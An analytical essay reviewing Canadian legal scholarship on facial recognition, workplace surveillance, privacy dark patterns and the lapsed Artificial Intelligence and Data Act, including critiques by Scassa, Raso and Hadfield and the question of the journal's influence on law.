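*Game Face* (Senthe, 2025) begins with an invented story about facial recognition at a Detroit Lions game. Marcella Tate takes her father to his first game, and the system flags him at the gate as a security risk. Guards show him a grainy picture of another Black man and question him for nearly an hour. By the time a supervisor admits the system may have made an error, her father has missed the first half.

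Senthe's conference draft is about American law and the National Football League (NFL). The American constitution protects people against unreasonable searches by the state, so a fan challenging a face scan would first have to show that the state was involved. That may be easier at a publicly owned stadium. Even then, courts have upheld physical searches at NFL games because fans consented by going through them. Senthe fears that courts will apply the same reasoning to face scans, and that a fan who enters a stadium where a notice is posted may have little ground to object.

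Illinois offers more protection through its 2008 biometric privacy law, which requires companies to tell people about scans and get their consent. Illinois courts applied the law to an amusement park that took a fingerprint without doing so. Texas also has a biometric law, and Orrick's *Facial Recognition Technology Use in Stadiums* (2025) reports that the state's attorney general obtained a $1.375 billion settlement over alleged collection without consent. Senthe objects to how much protection varies from state to state.

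She also argues that the harm falls unequally. Studies have found that facial recognition makes more errors with people who are not white, and she places this in a longer history of surveilling Black people that includes slave patrols. Consent can't fix this, because Mr. Tate could have read and accepted a clear notice and still been mistaken for someone else.

Senthe tentatively proposes a compensation fund for people harmed by misidentification, discrimination or data breaches. In one version, technology companies, stadiums and others that profit from facial recognition would finance it. In another, companies would pay only after violating a state privacy law. The first version better fits her own story of a stadium detaining the wrong man, since a stadium could make that mistake while complying with a notice-and-consent law.

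Mr. Tate's story fits the NFL's system less well. According to the draft, the league announced facial recognition for all 32 stadiums in 2024, but a footnote cites a report that the league used it only for credentialing, which means verifying the identity of staff and other authorized people. That compares each face with the person's own stored photograph. The system that misidentified Mr. Tate compares everyone at the gate with a list of suspects, so a false match can affect someone who isn't on the list. Stadiums could adopt that kind of system, and other venues have faced lawsuits over scanning fans, but the league's announcement alone doesn't show that NFL crowds are scanned this way.

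Senthe writes in the abstract that many of the same legislative gaps exist in Canada. Canadian regulators have nevertheless acted under existing law. In April 2023, British Columbia's commissioner found that 12 Canadian Tire stores had broken privacy law by using facial recognition, according to McInnes Cooper (2023). Bill C-36 would also let someone like Mr. Tate ask for an explanation if an automated system had a "legal or similarly significant effect" on him, though it is debatable whether an hour in a security room would qualify. The bill would cover software that only assists a guard, whereas Quebec's rule applies only to fully automated decisions.

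### Monitored workers and misleading screens

In *Slouching Toward Regulation* (2023), Thompson and Molnar assess whether Ontario's Bill 88 solves the harms of workplace surveillance. The bill became law in April 2022 and requires employers with at least 25 employees to have a written policy on electronic monitoring. Fasken's *Now you see me* (2022) explains that the policy must tell employees whether and how their employer monitors them. An employer could apparently meet that requirement while monitoring employees very intrusively, as long as the policy describes the monitoring accurately.

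Bill C-36 would not fill this gap for most Ontario workers. Like PIPEDA, it covers employees' information only in federally regulated businesses, such as banks and airlines, and Ontario has no general private-sector privacy law. Molnar (2025) surveyed monitoring in shops, factories and offices, as well as automated hiring tools, in *Surveillance and Algorithmic Management at Work*, a report for Ontario's privacy commissioner.

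*Navigating the Shadows* (Gaulton, Kelly and Burkell, 2025) studies privacy dark patterns, which are screen designs that manipulate people into agreeing to give up information. It sorts these designs into obstruction, such as hiding a website's "reject" button several screens away; obfuscation, such as describing a choice in confusing language; and pressure, such as asking repeatedly until the user gives in.

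Gaulton and colleagues conclude that PIPEDA is much weaker against dark patterns than the GDPR or California's consumer privacy law, because it lacks financial penalties and binding enforcement. Bill C-36 would address much of that criticism. Osler's *The Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (Bill C-36)* (2026) lists penalties, powers to make orders and a private right to sue. But Gaulton and colleagues found that regulators struggle under all three laws, because both users and automated detection tools often miss dark patterns. They want regulators to have better tools and more capacity to find them.

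### How much should consent and deletion cost?

The Canadian Marketing Association's *Privacy Law Pitfalls* (2022) argues that the GDPR has worked much better in theory than in practice and warns Canada against copying it, partly because of the burden on small businesses. The association represents companies that use personal data to sell things, so it has an interest in lighter rules, but some of its concern is reasonable. If one deletion request forced a company to retrain a large language model, the expense could be far out of proportion to the privacy gained.

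Requiring consent can also make a useful system less accurate. If members of one group refuse more often, a developer will have less data about them, which may worsen the data bias that worried Henderson and colleagues.

These arguments don't justify every failure to ask for consent. Respondus could easily have let students choose whether their data was used to improve its product, and websites can work without dark patterns. When people want their data deleted, a sensible compromise would be to require retraining only if the model can reveal something harmful about a person and less demanding methods have failed.

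Bill C-36 would instead let an organization use personal information without consent when it has a "legitimate interest". The interest must outweigh any foreseeable harm to the person, a reasonable person must expect the use, and the purpose can't be to influence someone's behaviour or decisions. The last condition would rule out much targeted advertising. But a private testing company might argue that improving its cheating detector is a legitimate interest, and the dispute would then be over whether test-takers expect their recordings to be used to train it.

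## What did the journal add to the debate on the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, and has it influenced Canadian law?

The journal appears to have published no article devoted mainly to AIDA. Rostama and Scassa wrote about enforcement under the privacy part of Bill C-27, and Dolny and Sinnadurai considered proposed AI legislation alongside privacy law. The closest to a study of AIDA is Raso's *Interoperable AI Regulation*, published in the 2026 special issue after the bill had lapsed. Even that article focuses less on the bill than on an idea its supporters often repeated, that Canada's AI law should be interoperable with Europe's.

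### How AIDA would have worked

As introduced in 2022, AIDA placed its duties on the people "responsible" for an AI system, meaning anyone who designed, developed or supplied it, or managed its operation, in the course of international or interprovincial trade. The law firm Deeth Williams Wall's *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023) shows this text alongside the later changes. The reference to trade kept the bill within Parliament's constitutional powers. AIDA did not apply to federal government institutions, or to anything under the control of the defence minister or the heads of two intelligence agencies.

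Suppose a Toronto company sells software that ranks job applicants for employers across Canada. According to Scassa (2023), in *Regulating AI in Canada*, the company would have had to:

1. Assess whether its software was a high-impact system, and keep a record of how it decided.
2. If it was, set up measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output.
3. Monitor compliance with those measures and publish a description of the system.
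4. Notify the minister as soon as feasible if the system caused material harm or was likely to.

"Harm" meant physical or psychological harm to an individual, damage to their property, or economic loss. The definition of "biased output" relied on the prohibited grounds of discrimination in the Canadian Human Rights Act.

The company could not have completed the first step by reading the bill, because the bill left the definition of a high-impact system to regulations, which are rules that the cabinet or a minister makes under a statute without another vote in Parliament. The cabinet would also have decided what counted as material harm, who could audit a system and nearly everything about the financial penalties. Scassa called the bill almost a "regulatory blank cheque" and warned that the regulations might never come. Canada's anti-spam law, passed in 2010, included a right to sue that still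 had no effect in 2023 because nobody had written the regulations for it.

The minister of innovation would have enforced AIDA. With reasonable grounds, he could have demanded records or ordered an audit at the company's expense, and he could have shut down a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. Serious failures could have led to penalties or prosecution. The bill would also have created an AI and Data Commissioner, but the commissioner would have been a senior official in the minister's own department whose job was to assist him. A rejected job applicant could not have complained to either of them under AIDA and would have needed another law, such as human rights legislation.

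### What the government proposed to change

In November 2023 the minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent the House of Commons industry committee a set of amendments that rewrote much of the bill. The main one, as Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), his department, explained it, was a list of seven uses that would make a system high-impact:

- decisions about employment, including hiring, pay and dismissal
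- decisions about whether to provide someone with a service, at what cost and in what order of priority
- identifying people by their biometric information without consent, or using it to assess their behaviour or state of mind
- moderating or ranking content on online platforms
- health care and emergency services, except for medical devices
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies about the people before them
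- police work

The Toronto company would now have known that its software was covered. The cabinet could have changed the list later, but only after considering how severe and widespread the harm might be and whether another law already dealt with it.

The amendments also divided the duties by role. The developer of a machine learning model would have had to follow rules about training data and document the model in a "model card." The supplier of a high-impact system would have had to assess its foreseeable uses, and the operator to stop using it after serious harm until it was fixed. General-purpose systems, such as chatbots that can do many kinds of work, would have needed an outside assessment before release, and their makers would have had to use "best efforts" to let the public recognize AI-generated output.

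The commissioner would have gained the power to investigate companies, enter their premises and test their systems. The minister would have kept the power to order a company to fix a problem, and the commissioner would have stayed in the minister's department.

### Two detailed critiques, both published elsewhere

Scassa sits on the journal's board, but her critique of AIDA appeared in the Canadian Bar Review, six months before the amendments. The government had described its approach as "agile", a term from software development. Scassa replied that agile regulation requires a regulator that experiments, measures the results and adapts, and that postponing the important decisions is not agile regulation. She also thought the bill's definition of harm focused too much on individuals. A biased hiring tool can keep a whole group poorer even if no single applicant can prove that she was rejected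 because of it. Scassa wanted the government to scrap the bill and consult the public properly.

The amendments met her objection about the missing definition and gave the commissioner more independence in practice, but they left enforcement in a department that also promotes the AI industry. In *Missed opportunities in AI regulation*, published in the journal Data & Policy, Brandusescu and Sieber (2025) make that conflict one of their main complaints and compare it to the failure of nuclear agencies that had to promote and regulate the same industry. They also criticize AIDA for leaving out workers' rights, including those of workers abroad who screen disturbing material for technology companies. They report that the department held more than 300 invitation-only meetings about Bill C-27 after introducing it, only nine of them with members of civil society.

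Scassa's article is the best starting point for understanding AIDA's provisions. Raso's is useful for a different reason, because neither of these critiques examines the goal of interoperability itself.

### The minister's case for interoperable rules

The conference draft of the article, Raso's *Interoperable AI Regulation* (2025), draws on a committee hearing of September 26, 2023. Sébastien Lemire, a Bloc Québécois MP, asked whether AIDA provided for future harmonization with European law, or even automatic updates. Champagne answered "Absolutely" and said that "interoperability is essential". He reasoned that a system built to comply with AIDA should also satisfy the EU's AI Act, so that a Canadian company could sell it in Europe without redesigning it. According to Raso, MPs from across the parties shared this concern.

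The amendments brought the two laws closer in several ways. For example, AIDA's obligations would have begun only when a system reached the market or went into use, so companies would not have had to prove compliance during research and development.

This fell well short of making the laws interchangeable. The EU's act prohibited some kinds of AI and AIDA prohibited none, as Scassa had pointed out, so a system could have been legal under AIDA but banned in Europe. The European text was also still changing when Champagne sent his amendments. Raso's draft leaves open how interoperable AIDA was, because she is interested in why legislators wanted interoperability at all.

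### From computers to borders to statutes

Raso traces interoperability to the design of computer systems. In the 1990s it meant, for instance, that a word processor could use a chart made in a separate graphing program. Engineers can achieve this by agreeing on a common format or by building software in modules so that they can replace one part without breaking the others.

In the late 1990s, governments shared the "e-government" goal of connecting their agencies' systems so that people could get many services through a single website. Many of these projects failed, and critics often blamed a lack of integration, so the usual remedy was more interoperability.

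Border control is Raso's most striking example of where this can lead. A British system called Cerberus takes information about travellers and goods from many sources and sorts it into common categories, such as person, object and location. Officials can then search all of it for risks. Combining the data this way also determines how much the state can know about a traveller and which agencies can act on that knowledge. Raso quotes the European Union's data protection supervisor, who described interoperability as a political choice before a technical one.

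Legal scholars later applied the term to laws. Urs Gasser and John Palfrey, whom Raso discusses, use it for legal norms that work together within a country or across borders. Rolf Weber argues that without interoperable rules, powerful states will tend to apply their own laws beyond their borders, and weaker states will lose control over what happens at home. This argument should appeal to a country of Canada's size.

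### Legislation as a boundary object

In the published article, Raso argues that this history carries a political preference for harmony over discord and consistency over plurality. That preference makes sense for software, since two programs that handle a file format differently don't work together and nobody gains from the difference, but Raso thinks a statute serves a different purpose in a democracy.

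She explains that job with the sociological concept of a boundary object, something that several communities use and recognize but that means different things to each of them. A nurse and a lab technician, for example, look for different things in a patient's medical record, but it has enough common structure for them to work on the same case. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the term in 1989 in a study of a zoology museum, where amateurs and professionals had to cooperate.

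Raso's draft treated interoperability as the boundary object, a word that engineers, officials and legislators all used in their own ways. The published version gives that role to legislation instead. This is a more ambitious claim because it concerns the purpose of statutes in general, not just one fashionable word.

Raso holds that making sense of a complex subject requires disagreement, and that managing and resolving it is a vital function of law. AIDA's term "high-impact system" may illustrate her point, though the example is not hers. A software company would read it as a test of whether it had to spend money on compliance. A human rights lawyer would ask whether it covered the tools most likely to discriminate, and a union would ask about the software that monitors its members. Debating a bill makes these groups discover that they disagree, and Parliament then has to settle on one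 text.

### Does interoperability really suppress disagreement?

Raso's argument is most convincing against the automatic updates that Lemire asked about, since they would change Canadian law without a Canadian debate. It is less convincing when legislators debate a European rule and then choose to adopt it. Critics also challenged AIDA despite the wish for harmony, and their dispute was unresolved when the bill died. By Raso's own account, Microsoft and Meta told the committee that the bill was too strict, while scholars complained that it lacked key parts of the EU's act.

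Inconsistent rules also cause problems. CEIMIA, a Montreal AI centre, warns in its policy brief *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) that the rush to write new rules is causing fragmentation and confusion. In *Canada's AI Coordination Gap*, Naglie (2026) focuses on differences within Canada, where a small company may have to build its product to several specifications to reach what is really one market. He wants a federal baseline of core protections and a way for compliance in one province to count in another, but he says the rules need not be uniform.

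That version of interoperability allows more plurality than Raso's criticism suggests. But legislators would still have to decide which protections belong in the baseline, and they couldn't do so on grounds of efficiency alone.

Gillian Hadfield, then a University of Toronto law professor and a member of the government's AI advisory council, opposed copying European law for other reasons. In *Submission to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology*, Hadfield (2023) argued that no Canadian policymaker had had substantive input into the EU's rules, and that tying a statute to them would make the statute hard to update. She instead proposed mutual recognition, in which countries would accept each other's approval of AI systems, just as Germany lets people drive with an Ontario licence because it trusts Ontario's test.

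This would let Canada keep its own rules, but only if Europe agreed that they were rigorous enough. Canada might have to copy some European law to get that agreement. It would also have to consider the United States. Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks* places Canada's June 2026 AI strategy between Europe's rights-centred regulation and America's market-first approach. The further apart those two approaches are, the harder it is for Canada to fit in with both.

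Hadfield and Raso disagree much more about regulations. Hadfield wanted AIDA to leave most of the detail to regulations, because the government can change them faster than a statute and experts can help write them. She also thought the commissioner should remain a ministerial appointee, since enforcing the law would involve political trade-offs that an elected government ought to oversee. Raso sees a democratic role for statutes that she does not see for regulations. By her reasoning, if the cabinet defines "high-impact" after the bill passes, MPs vote on the bill before the most important debate has begun.

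Raso is more persuasive on the basic question of whom a law covers. The government could consult people on regulations, but its record on Bill C-27 gives little reason to expect wide consultation. Hadfield is more persuasive on technical standards, which will go out of date quickly. The 2023 amendments were a reasonable compromise, because Parliament would have voted on an initial list that the cabinet could then revise.

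Hadfield disliked that list because it covered whole sectors, including harmless uses within them. One of her examples was software for managing medical appointments, which she did not consider obviously high-impact. But a year earlier, Henderson and colleagues had discussed software of this kind, a double-booking model that was biased. Their article would have been a useful reply to her, and it suggests that even "actual impact", the test she preferred, is hard to judge without studying the particular tool.

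### Has the journal influenced Canadian law?

Raso's article came too late to affect AIDA. Earlier articles had a better chance of influencing it, but there is little evidence that anyone in government used them.

Scassa's critique cites the article by Henderson and colleagues twice, once on the advantages of preventing harm over compensating for it and once on the different kinds of bias. These citations brought the journal's work into the debate on AIDA, but Scassa had co-written the article. Hadfield's brief cites nothing from the journal, which means little because it has no footnotes. The department's explanation of the amendments doesn't mention the journal either.

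These few documents don't rule out citations elsewhere. A citation in a court decision would be better evidence of influence, because judges make law. So would a citation in the British Columbia Law Institute's report on AI liability or the Law Commission of Ontario's papers on AI, because both bodies recommend changes to the law.

Some of the journal's authors, including Christian, Molnar and Henderson, have also worked for or advised public bodies. This work may well have influenced policy, but that would be evidence of their expertise, not of the journal's reach. Advice is also often unsuccessful. For example, Hadfield urged the committee on November 6, 2023, to drop the list of sectors, but three weeks later the government sent the list with all seven sectors still on it.

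The closest match between a journal article and a proposed rule is in health care. The amended AIDA would have covered health care uses that Henderson and colleagues had found outside Health Canada's device rules. It would also have covered decisions about who gets a service first. Henderson and colleagues identified another gap for tools that hospitals build for their own patients, but the bill would probably not have covered these because it applied only to interprovincial and international trade. The department credited "stakeholders" and parliamentarians for its changes without naming the article, and it could easily have noticed the gap in the device rules itself. The amendments never became law, so this match does not connect the journal to a change in Canadian law.

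Downloads show only that people are opening the articles. On the Canadian Journal of Law and Technology's *Most Popular Papers* list, as updated on April 14, 2026, Thomasen and Dunn's introduction to the We Robot issue ranks first, Christian's article on criminal justice fourth, Raso's article eighth, and Henderson and colleagues' article tenth. Half of the ten papers came out of the We Robot conference.

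The list ranks articles by average full-text downloads per day since posting. This favours new work, because interest in an article is usually highest in its first weeks, when the journal and the authors are announcing it. For example, an article with 200 downloads in its first 50 days averages four a day and would rank above one with 3,000 downloads over 1,500 days, which averages two. Tenth place is therefore more impressive for Henderson and colleagues' article, about four years after publication, than it would be for one from the latest issue. The figures don't show whether the people downloading it were students, judges or officials drafting the next AI bill.
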